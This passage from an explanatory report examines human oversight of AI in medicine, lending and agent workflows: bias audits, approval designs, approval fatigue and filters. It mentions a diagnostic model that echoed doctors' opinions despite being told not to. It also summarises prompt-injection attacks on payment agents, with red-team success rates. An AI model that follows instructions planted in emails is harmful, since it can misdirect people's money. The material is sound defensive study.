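With images, the danger is that a radiologist will miss a cancer the software hasn't marked, so it makes sense to search the whole image before switching on the marks. No trial described here compared this with showing the marks first in mammography, and a clinic should time both approaches on its own cases.

The order in which a doctor and a language model answer can affect the model's answer as well as the doctor's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of those cases, the AI's own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had instructions to ignore the doctor's view but sometimes failed to, so a doctor who wants a second opinion may get their own opinion repeated.

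Overall scores did not differ significantly between doctors who saw the AI's answer first and those who gave their own answer first, although the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. A hospital can get most of the benefits of both orders by running the model on the patient's record alone and hiding the output until the doctor has entered a brief opinion. This will take longer. In the trial, doctors who answered first spent about a minute more per case, on top of ten or eleven minutes, though that difference could be chance.

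Opinions that doctors enter in a few seconds, or in the same words for every patient, are a sign that the check is failing. If doctors send their opinions to the model, the hospital should rerun a sample of cases without those opinions. The model's results are not independent if they match the doctors' opinions much more often when the opinions are included.

### Where to put the second reader

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend having two radiologists read every breast screening image, but that several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain this. The MASAI trial used one reader for most exams and added a second for those with the highest AI risk scores. A hospital that does this should hide the first reader's opinion from the second and send disagreements to a third person or a meeting.

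The obvious sign of failure is a rise in interval cancers among women with low scores, but it takes up to two years to appear. Rereading a random sample of low-scoring mammograms is quicker but finds very few cancers. If the software gives the top score to 87% of detectable cancers and screening finds 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 1,000 of these mammograms contain only about one cancer that radiologists would normally find.

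Tracking how often readers disagree can reveal problems sooner. If second readers almost never differ from first readers on images the AI scores highly, they may be copying the first reader or trusting the score. The hospital can check by mixing in old mammograms of cancers that an earlier reader missed.

### Training with known errors

The Pakistani trial suggests that a general course on AI is not enough. The mammography experiments suggest that trainees should practise on cases in which the AI is wrong, including many in which it has missed something, since misses misled the ten readers much more than false marks did. Trainees should then see at once what they overlooked. Most of the AI's suggestions should still be right, as they are in clinical use.

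This is a reasoned guess, because none of the trials compared doctors who had trained on planted errors with doctors who had not. The hospital should therefore measure the effect using later cases that the doctors do not know are tests.

Training has failed if doctors do well on the practice set but do not improve on these hidden cases. It has also failed if it only makes them more suspicious. In breast screening, they would then call back more women for further tests without finding more cancers. For comparison, the false-positive rate in the MASAI trial was 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without.

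### Protecting time to read

In the eye-tracking study that AuntMinnie reports, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no visible AI marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Managers who expect AI to speed up every reading are therefore pressuring radiologists to ignore some of the marks.

Radiologists could use the time that triage saves to read the remaining mammograms more slowly. If two radiologists each read the same 10,000 mammograms, they make 20,000 readings. Cutting that by 44% leaves about 11,200 readings and, at 30 seconds per reading, saves around 73 hours. Spending ten extra seconds on every remaining reading would use 31 of those hours. But a department short of staff will want all 73, so the hospital should set the number of cases per session before it introduces the software.

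Doctors may not be checking AI results carefully if they spend the same time on difficult and easy images. Another warning sign is that they reject a smaller share of AI suggestions when the day's list is long, since the quality of the suggestions does not depend on how many patients are waiting.

### Practising without AI

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some change in skills is normal when a tool takes over part of a task. For example, an endoscopist who relies on the software to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider such changes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. They recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation without AI, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

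Switching the AI off for real patients can mean missed adenomas. If the software adds 8 points to the detection rate, about eight in every 100 patients examined without it leave with adenomas it would have helped to find. If the Norwegian results are a better guide, experienced endoscopists do just as well without it, but inexperienced ones find fewer polyps. Recorded videos are a safer way to practise, but they test only whether doctors notice polyps, not how well they handle the instrument.

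The sign of failure is a falling unaided detection rate among similar patients, and a hospital needs a lot of data to see it. Reliably detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, takes about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. With 100 colonoscopies, one endoscopist's rate has a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points either way. A department should therefore record its baseline before it installs the software, pool its doctors' results, and count large adenomas and cancers separately, so that finding more tiny growths does not hide a fall in their detection.

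## Testing for bias across many decisions

A lender has to pool its decisions to see whether one group of applicants fares worse than another, just as a hospital has to pool its doctors' results to see whether they are losing skill. Suppose the invented lender's 10,000 monthly applicants belong to two groups, A and B. The table shows the model's outputs before any officer reviews a case. "Creditworthy" means that a full check of the file shows the applicant meets the lender's own policy.

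| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Approved | 4,900 (70%) | 1,650 (55%) |
| Creditworthy | 5,000 | 1,750 |
| Creditworthy but refused | 200 (4%) | 200 (11.4%) |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 100 (5%) | 100 (8%) |

These are the same 600 errors as before. The model wrongly refuses 200 people in each group, so an officer who caught all of these refusals might conclude that the model treats the groups alike. The difference appears only after dividing by the number of creditworthy applicants, 5,000 in A and 1,750 in B, most of whom never reach the officer's queue. The officer also may not know which group an applicant belongs to.

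### Measuring the gap

Clarify, an AWS bias-testing service now closed to new customers, calculated these measures automatically, but a lender can calculate them from counts of decisions and outcomes with a few lines of code.

| Measure | Calculation | Lender's result | Name in Clarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap | Approval rate in A minus approval rate in B | 70% − 55% = 15 points | Difference in positive proportions in predicted labels (DPPL) |
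| Approval ratio | Approval rate in B divided by approval rate in A | 55 ÷ 70 = 0.79 | Disparate impact (DI) |
| Gap in wrongful refusals | Share of creditworthy people refused in B minus the same share in A | 11.4% − 4% = 7.4 points | Recall difference (RD) |

Recall here is the share of creditworthy people whom the model approves, which is 96% in A and 88.6% in B. The rest are wrongly refused, so the difference in recall equals the gap in wrongful refusals. Clarify can also measure the approval gap in the past decisions used as training data, with a metric called difference in proportions of labels (DPL). A lender that trains a model on its old decisions should calculate DPL first, because the model can learn any gap in those decisions.

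The word "positive" has opposite meanings in different sources. AWS's *Pre-training Data Bias* calls an outcome positive when it favours the person, so a wrongful refusal is a false negative. Many credit researchers call a prediction of default positive, which makes the same refusal a false positive. A lender should check which meaning a vendor's report uses before comparing the report's figures with its own.

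An approval ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign. The threshold is a rule of thumb from American hiring guidelines of 1978, not a legal limit for credit. The lender's ratio of 0.79 falls just below it. With this many applicants, the 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error is only about 2 points.

### Why the measures can conflict

If the model made no mistakes, it would approve 71.4% of group A and 58.3% of group B, because those are the shares that meet the policy. The approval gap would still be 13 points and the ratio 0.82. The model's errors therefore account for only about 2 of the 15 points, and the lender's policy accounts for the rest.

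If the lender equalised approval rates at 70%, it would have to approve 2,100 people in B. Only 1,750 applicants in B are creditworthy, so at least 350 loans would go to people who fail the policy. If it instead reduced wrongful refusals in B to 4%, the rate in A, it would approve another 130 people. That would raise B's approval rate to 59.3%, still nearly 11 points below A's.

The approval rate in a group is

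share creditworthy × share of these approved + share not creditworthy × share of these approved.

Group B's approval rate is 0.583 × 0.886 + 0.417 × 0.08 = 0.55. If two groups differ in the share who are creditworthy, a model with the same error rates in both must have different approval rates. The only exception is a model that approves creditworthy and other applicants at the same rate, which would be useless.

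The choice of measure is partly a choice about what counts as fair. *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations* (Luong, Kumar and Lang, 2021) describes the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics compared how often it wrongly labelled people in different racial groups as high-risk, while its developer compared how often its high-risk labels were correct in each group.

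A lender should calculate both the approval gap and the gap in wrongful refusals, because they reveal different faults. The gap in wrongful refusals is measured against the lender's own policy, so it can't show that the policy shuts out people who would repay. The approval gap can be a sign of a bad policy, but it can also come from real differences in income or debt.

### Repayment that nobody observes

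Ideally, a lender would judge its decisions by whether each applicant would have repaid, but it never learns this for the people it refuses. If a model wrongly treats people from one neighbourhood as likely to default, the lender refuses them and never collects the evidence that would correct the error.

The lender could approve a few people at random from just below its cut-off. This gives direct evidence but costs money. If the lender approved 50 such borrowers and 60% repaid, it would lose $70,000, using the earlier figures of $1,000 earned on a good loan and $5,000 lost on a bad one. Twenty people would also have defaulted on loans made in the expectation that many borrowers would not repay.

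Rechecking files against the policy costs less. To include about 200 creditworthy people from each group, the lender would draw 280 random files from A and 343 from B, which would take about 125 hours to review at 12 minutes each. The margin of error for the gap in wrongful refusals would be about 5 points, so the lender would find a gap between 2 and 13 points. That is enough to show a gap exists but not to track small changes in it. An insurer can check treatment denials the same way, by asking whether each patient met the medical criteria.

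### Reviewers given fair and biased advice

The large experiment that the EDPS relies on suggests that a lender can't skip measuring a model's bias and count on its officers to correct it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the experiment online for the European Commission's research centre and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

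The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the lending task, each received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and then chose how much to pay back. For the hiring task, each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. They used the results to train two models for each task. The "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

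Then 1,411 banking and personnel professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The screens showed how each characteristic affected the grade, and the researchers told participants whether relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

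The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they did not follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

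The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic model, which gave men higher grades, it turned into a preference for men, and Italians also did worse. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

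Parts of the study's design limit what a bank can conclude from it. The loans were tiny, and the professionals saw only six facts about each person. The fair banking model was also less accurate than the generic one (84.5% compared with 91.7%), so someone paid for good predictions had little reason to prefer it. But a bank's officers may face a similar conflict between accuracy and fairness.

Thirteen of the professionals took part in interviews and workshops afterwards. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They thought they could judge an applicant's particular circumstances better than the AI, but they wanted more guidance on when to override it. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right.

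### Learning from feedback

Luong and colleagues gave people that feedback, and the results were better. In their experiment, 63 American business students each judged 100 real LendingClub applications, half of which had turned out to be bad loans. The researchers randomly labelled the applicants Purple or Orange, so the labels were unrelated to repayment. Students made a first decision, saw the AI's prediction, and could then revise it. After every ten applications, they learned how the loans had performed and how much they themselves had earned.

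For 28 students, the AI refused 20% of good loans in both the Purple and Orange groups. For the other 35, it refused 60% of good Purple loans and 20% of good Orange ones, and it approved 20% of bad Purple loans and 60% of bad Orange ones.

Students who used the biased AI discriminated in the same direction as the AI, but much less. Their gap in wrongful refusals was 8 points larger than the gap among students who used the even-handed AI, and their gap in wrongful approvals was 10.4 points larger. In the last five rounds, they earned the imaginary bank an average of $4,546 more per round than the biased AI would have earned alone. Students who used the even-handed AI earned $2,395 less per round than that AI would have earned alone.

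The students may have learned that the AI was often wrong without noticing which applicants it was wrong about. The biased AI was right only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the even-handed AI. Students trusted the biased AI less, but on a scale of 1 to 7 they rated it 4.8 for treating applicants equally, compared with 5.1 for the even-handed AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Bank officers would get a much weaker signal that something was wrong from a model that was accurate overall but biased against a small group.

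The experiment also gave students information that a lender doesn't have. They learned the outcome of every loan within minutes, including the ones they refused, because LendingClub had funded them all. A bank waits months or years to see a default.

Rechecked files are a practical substitute. The lender could tell each officer every month which refusals a more careful review found to be wrong. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of its experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The lender should present this data as information about particular mistakes, because officers told only that group B has too few approvals may start to favour applicants from B regardless of the file, which is also discrimination.

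### Audits that find what file review misses

One way to test a model directly is to change one fact in a file and see whether the output changes. Donald Bowen and colleagues did this with large language models in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They varied the applicant's race and credit score in real mortgage applications and asked models from three leading companies whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

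The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical files. The differences were largest for riskier loans and applicants with low credit scores. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap.

Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, because a lender can repeat it on a few hundred of its own files whenever it changes the model or the prompt. It works less well for information related to race, such as a name, address or school. A model that never sees an applicant's race may still infer it from these, so the lender should vary them too.

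A medical audit shows why the choice of standard matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

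The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so comparing them with actual costs would have shown no problem. A nurse checking one patient's score against that patient's past bills would also have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' illnesses. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

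### Choosing the groups

A lender's own test starts with deciding which groups to compare. The law provides the initial list, based on traits such as sex, age and ethnic origin, and the lender can add groups that its products might affect, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories. The lender should also check some combinations, because a model can treat women and older people well on average and still treat older women badly.

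Approval rates for small groups are imprecise. With 100 applicants and an approval rate of 55%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The lender can pool a year of applications for a small group if the model has not changed much over that year. It should choose the groups and measures before it sees the results, because anyone who compares 50 groups will find a few gaps by chance.

### Obtaining the group data

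The lender next has to find out which group each applicant belongs to. EU data protection law puts extra limits on "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a European bank could already test for gaps between men and women or between age groups without relying on an exception for sensitive data.

The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, made it easier to test for the rest. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* now extends this to deployers and to other AI systems. A bank may therefore use applicants' ethnic origin to test a credit model that it bought from someone else, if this is strictly necessary to detect bias that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm fundamental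 rights. It must also:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work;
- pseudonymise the data, secure it and limit its reuse;
- control and record who has access;
- keep it from other parties;
- delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties may prevent a bank from sending the data to an outside testing firm, so the bank should get legal advice before hiring one. Because of the deletion rule, it may have to collect the data again for a later test. It can keep the totals for each group, as long as nobody can identify individuals from them.

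The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that bias can come from deployers' actions as well as from a system's design. It applies the new article from 2 February 2025 so that providers can prepare for the high-risk rules, although the amendment entered into force only in July 2026. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for a strict necessity test, which the final article includes.

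Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require deployers to do it. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias in their data, but a bank that only uses a model it bought could comply with this part of the Act without comparing its own approvals across groups.

Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking for an applicant's race, with exceptions such as mortgages. For other loans, lenders usually estimate it from the applicant's surname and address. Errors in these estimates make gaps in approval rates look smaller. Suppose the estimate is right for 85% of the people in each of the invented lender's groups, and its errors are unrelated to who gets approved. The lender would then measure approval rates of 68.9% and 59.4%, and a ratio of 0.86 instead of 0.79, so it would pass the 0.80 rule of thumb only because of those errors.

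### Testing each stage

A lender's decision usually passes through several stages, and each can add to the gap between groups. Fixed rules may refuse some applicants before the model sees them. The model then makes its recommendation, and officers may override it. The lender should calculate the bias measures after each stage, because testing only the final decisions would not show where a gap began.

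Review can reduce errors for everyone and still help one group more than another. At the invented lender, 332 of the 400 wrongful refusals reach the queue. Suppose half come from group A and half from group B, and officers correct 70% of those in A but only 50% of those in B. The overall correction rate is still 60%, so the usual monitoring would not reveal the difference.

| | Wrongful refusals in A | Wrongful refusals in B | Gap |
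|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.0% | 11.4% | 7.4 points |
| After review, 60% corrected in both groups | 2.0% | 5.7% | 3.7 points |
| After review, 70% corrected in A and 50% in B | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.0 points |

The lender should also compare, by group, how often officers overturn correct approvals, which the table leaves out. In the last row, review has narrowed the percentage-point gap, but creditworthy people in B are now four times as likely as those in A to be refused, up from about three times. The lender should report the rates themselves so that nobody can pick the comparison that looks better.

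### Finding the cause and retesting

A gap alone does not show what caused it, so the lender can compare applicants with similar incomes and debts, then read a sample of wrongful refusals from group B. Suppose 120 of the 200 involve statements from a credit union popular with group B, and the document software misreads the layout of those statements. The same kind of mistake turned the caterer's $4,250 into $2,450. An officer could not have recognised the pattern from one statement.

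If the lender fixes the software, wrongful refusals in B fall to 80 of 1,750, or 4.6%. The approval rate in B rises to 59%, and the ratio to 0.84. An 11-point approval gap remains, so the lender would examine its policy next. It could remove one rule or variable at a time, rerun past applications, and see how much the gap and the expected losses change. If a variable widens the gap and hardly improves predictions of default, the lender has good reason to drop it.

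Lowering the threshold for group B alone would be simpler, but in American lending that would be intentional discrimination. After any change, the lender should repeat the whole test on recent applications that it did not use to choose the fix. It should also check that the fix has not harmed a third group or increased errors overall. If it retrains the model on officers' answers, any difference in how the officers treat the two groups can pass into the new model.

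### The Earnest settlement

In 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that it did little of this testing. The state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, all of which Earnest denies.

One allegation concerned the lender's model for refinancing student loans, which until September 2017 scored applicants partly on the average rate at which former students of their college defaulted. According to the attorney general, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The model would have treated two graduates of the same college alike, so an officer reading one file would have had no reason to suspect a racial effect.

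Other allegations concerned Earnest's fixed rules and its underwriters' decisions. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before assessing whether they could repay. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model's decisions and prices, although written policy required senior approval. Earnest had no established way of recording these exceptions, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had designed a later model partly to copy such discretionary decisions.

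Earnest also sometimes gave refused applicants the wrong reasons, because staff had to choose from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the factors the model used. Even a well-meaning lender could not have used those records to find the cause of a gap.

According to the attorney general, Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects. Under the settlement, it must test both its models and its automatic refusal rules every year, and schedule extra tests after "trigger events", which may include a model update, a new model or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep records of underwriters' decisions for four years, control overrides, and stop using college default rates and college rankings.

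The settlement also lists the data Earnest must keep for each application, including the model's inputs and prediction, how the company used the prediction, and the final decision. The list includes repayment history only for approved loans and does not mention the applicant's race, so Earnest can meet the record-keeping terms and still need to estimate race to run the tests.

### American law after April 2026

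The attorney general relied partly on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be illegal if it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Federal credit regulators no longer accept this theory. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains. The change took effect on 21 July.

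Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including through a proxy. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, the new commentary still covers neutral criteria that work as proxies for a protected characteristic if someone designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people. Under this wording, a lender that used a college default rate to exclude Black applicants would break the law, but one that used it because it predicts default probably would not, whatever the effect.

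Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, include the National Fair Housing Alliance and two companies that have a commercial interest in the outcome because they sell statistical analysis or bias-testing software to lenders. The plaintiffs argue that the law's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics covers effects as well as intentions. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second lawsuit on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

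Mortgage lenders have a separate reason to keep testing, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home financing. National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) describes a January 2026 proposal by the federal housing department to remove its regulations on such claims and leave the question to the courts. Removing them would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

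State law can also fill part of the gap. Massachusetts brought its case under its own consumer protection act as well as the federal credit law, and other states may do the same, although claims that depend on a violation of the federal law are now harder to make. A lender that stops testing because of the CFPB rule would save a few hundred hours a year. But if the courts restored the old rule, or a state opened an investigation, the lender would have to reconstruct its decisions by group from whatever records it had kept.

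## Reviewing generated text and agent actions

A lender can test a scoring model for bias because each output is either an approval or a refusal. A letter or clinical summary, by contrast, may contain a dozen statements with only one wrong, and it can also mislead by leaving something out. It rarely comes with a confidence score for each statement, so a threshold is of little use. The reviewer edits the text instead of accepting or replacing a single output, and may improve the wording but leave the error in. An agent, which is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, may also send an email or make a payment that is hard to undo.

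Organisations use several checks in turn: automatic filters, comparison with source documents, people who rate samples before launch, and a person who approves an action before it runs. American banks have to design these checks themselves because the regulators' model risk guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI.

### Filters and source checks

Amazon Bedrock, which gives AWS customers access to models from several companies, offers automatic checks called Guardrails. According to AWS, the content filters block harmful, hateful, sexual, violent or insulting text. Customers can also ban topics, and another filter detects and redacts personal information such as addresses and credit card numbers.

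These filters detect certain kinds of content but don't check whether text is correct. If a language model wrote the caterer's refusal letter, they could remove another customer's address from it, but they would let through an error such as "your monthly deposits of $2,450". They may also block text that the work requires, such as a doctor's description of an assault victim's injuries. On Microsoft's cloud, every customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filters act, but only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply to turn the filters partly or fully off. A hospital should run its own past notes through the filters and count how many legitimate notes they block.

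Guardrails can also compare a response with source data, which AWS calls a contextual grounding check. This could catch a letter that mentioned a missed payment that isn't in the caterer's file. It would not catch the $2,450 figure, because the document software had already put it in the file. Someone would have to compare the letter with the bank statement to catch that. The check also has little to examine when a letter omits a necessary warning.

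### Rating samples before launch

Before launch, people can rate a sample of drafts. Bedrock's evaluation service lets customers use their own staff for this, alongside automatic tests of accuracy, robustness and toxic language.

Raters need a form that separates different kinds of error. In the study protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician fills in such a form for every AI-written discharge document. Its categories include wrong facts, omissions, content unsupported by the source documents, contradictions, and language that is too complex or oversimplified. A lender could adapt the form for refusal letters by adding a category for reasons that played no part in the decision.

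If raters find no serious errors in 100 drafts, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. After 300 drafts with none, it could still be as high as about 1%, which would be 50 letters a month out of 5,000.

Once the system is live, staff edits show where drafts go wrong, but not every edit corrects an error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often changed names, doses and details of tests. They also turned paragraphs into lists and moved information under different headings. A hospital that counted every edit as an error would overestimate how many errors its drafts contain.

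### Three approval designs in Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio offers three ways to involve a person before an agent acts. In the strictest, the agent's builder marks certain tools as needing approval. Microsoft (2026) scheduled this option for general release in September, and its examples are sending emails, closing tickets and processing payments. When the agent tries to use one of these tools, it pauses and shows a description of the intended action. The pause does not depend on the agent's instructions, so the agent cannot skip it by misunderstanding them.

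The person can approve the action, deny it, or approve all actions of that type for the session. The last option is a much weaker design, because the person reviews only one action before the agent can take more of them unchecked.

In the third design, an AI model decides first. The designer supplies the documents and writes criteria, such as rejecting expense reports over $500 that lack a manager's prior approval. The model then approves or rejects each request and gives its reasons, as Microsoft described when it introduced the feature as a preview. People can make the decision at a later stage, but Microsoft's *Build advanced approvals in agent flows* explains that the designer can also set conditions that skip a stage or approve a request automatically, so people can veto only the requests that reach them.

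| Design | Requests a person answers if an agent makes 20 payments in a session | Checks on the 20th payment |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every sensitive action | 20 | One person |
| Approve for the session | 1 | None |
| AI decides first | 0 to 20, depending on the conditions | The AI, then a person if the conditions require one |

In the AI-first design, the person reads the model's explanation before deciding, which encourages automation bias. The AI stage also must not issue rejections that only people can legally make, such as medical denials in California.

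### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience.

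Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop reading them.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the check alone.

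Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and it benefits when customers let agents run longer. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, while an officer who approves a payment is accountable for it. However, the low stakes do not explain why the testers did worse as requests accumulated. Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment.

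People looked harder at plans than at permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Some rejections may only have been requests for changes, but plans come less often than permission requests and give the person something to judge. A bank could likewise ask an officer to approve one list of the day's payments, with totals and unusual items at the top, instead of 20 separate pop-ups. Anthropic still recommends, even with its automated check, that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live business.

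### An AI-drafted reply to a patient

Suppose the man with the broken hip, now home, writes to his doctor through the hospital's patient portal. One calf has been swollen and sore since Tuesday, and he asks whether to keep doing his exercises. A language model drafts a friendly reply saying that swelling is common after hip surgery and that he should raise the leg, continue the exercises and write again if it has not improved in a week. But swelling in one calf after hip surgery can be a sign of a blood clot, so a doctor should check it the same day.

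The content filters find nothing harmful, and the grounding check passes the draft because the hospital's leaflet describes swelling as common. Raters could have found the weakness before launch, but only if their sample included messages like this one and their form had a box for missed urgency. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* summarises an earlier simulation in which the model's errors tended to come from misjudging urgency, not from wrong medical facts. Filters and source checks are poorly suited to catching such errors.

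*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed drafts for 18 patient messages, four of which contained an error or a potentially harmful omission. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to fix the problem properly, including seven to nine who sent the draft unedited. At least four doctors per faulty draft therefore edited the text but left the problem in, so hospitals should not treat an edit as proof of careful review. Three quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

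The simulation was small, and more than a fifth of its drafts were faulty, which may be far more than in a working clinic. The Harvard summary suggests one reason doctors miss errors. Replies they wrote with the model's help had much the same content as its drafts, while replies they wrote without it were significantly different. The drafts seem to have shaped what doctors thought the answer should cover.

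Results from live use are also modest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors at a rural health system. The AI's answers often did not align with clinicians' answers.

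The hospital could therefore use a fixed rule to send any message about chest pain, breathlessness or swelling after surgery straight to a nurse, without a model-written draft. For other messages, the doctor could mark each one "today", "this week" or "routine" before the draft appears. The hospital should test both steps by planting faulty drafts, including some whose only fault is a missing warning.

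### An agent that prepares a payment

Suppose the bank has approved the caterer's loan and an AI agent is preparing the $15,000 payment. An email that appears to be from her arrives with a new account number, but a thief may have sent it.

Nothing in the payment would trigger a content filter, and a filter that hides account numbers could remove digits the approver needs to see. The source check is more useful here than in the patient's case, and it needs no AI. An ordinary program compares the payee, amount and account with the signed loan agreement and stops the payment if any of them differs. Before launch, staff can plant false account changes among past payments, run the agent on the full set and count how many of the false changes it accepts.

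The approval request should show the old and new account numbers side by side, along with the email that prompted the change. The officer can then call the caterer at the phone number already on file. If the request contains only "Pay $15,000 to the borrower", it looks correct and an officer will probably approve it.

An AI review stage should be able to stop this payment but not approve the change of account, because it may read the same fraudulent email as the agent. Emails and web pages can also hide instructions meant for the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried 72 such attacks ten times each, including attempts at financial fraud. None succeeded against three Claude models running with the automated check. About 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since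 updated. Whichever model it uses, a bank should not let the model's reading of an email decide where money goes.

Suppose the agent prepares 400 payments a month, of which 12 involve a changed account and 30 exceed the bank's limit for a single officer. A rule that requires approval only in those cases produces at most 42 requests a month, few enough for an officer to investigate each one. Copilot Studio's multistage approvals can add a second officer for payments over the limit. The bank should also review a sample of the payments that went through without approval, and should not let officers approve a whole session at once.

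It also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. Microsoft describes a review request for agents that operate a computer's screen. The request arrives by email with a deadline, a link to the agent's activity and a box where the reviewer types "Yes" or "No". A reviewer could type "Yes" without opening the link. If the deadline passes, the payment should stay unsent and another officer should get the request.

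### When the cloud provider reads the prompts

The provider may also review the same text. Its software scans customers' prompts and the model's responses for signs of abuse, such as fraud or hacking, and its staff may read what the software flags. The staff judge whether the customer has broken the provider's rules, not whether a reply to a patient is correct. The provider can suspend a customer that does not resolve a violation.

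On Microsoft's cloud, AI models normally review a sample of suspicious prompts first, and employees follow if necessary. Microsoft says that these employees can open only flagged material or material that forms part of a suspicious pattern, and need a manager's approval each time. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employees work there too. Terms at the three large cloud companies differ by model:

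| Provider and models | What it keeps | For how long | Whose staff may read it | Who may be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
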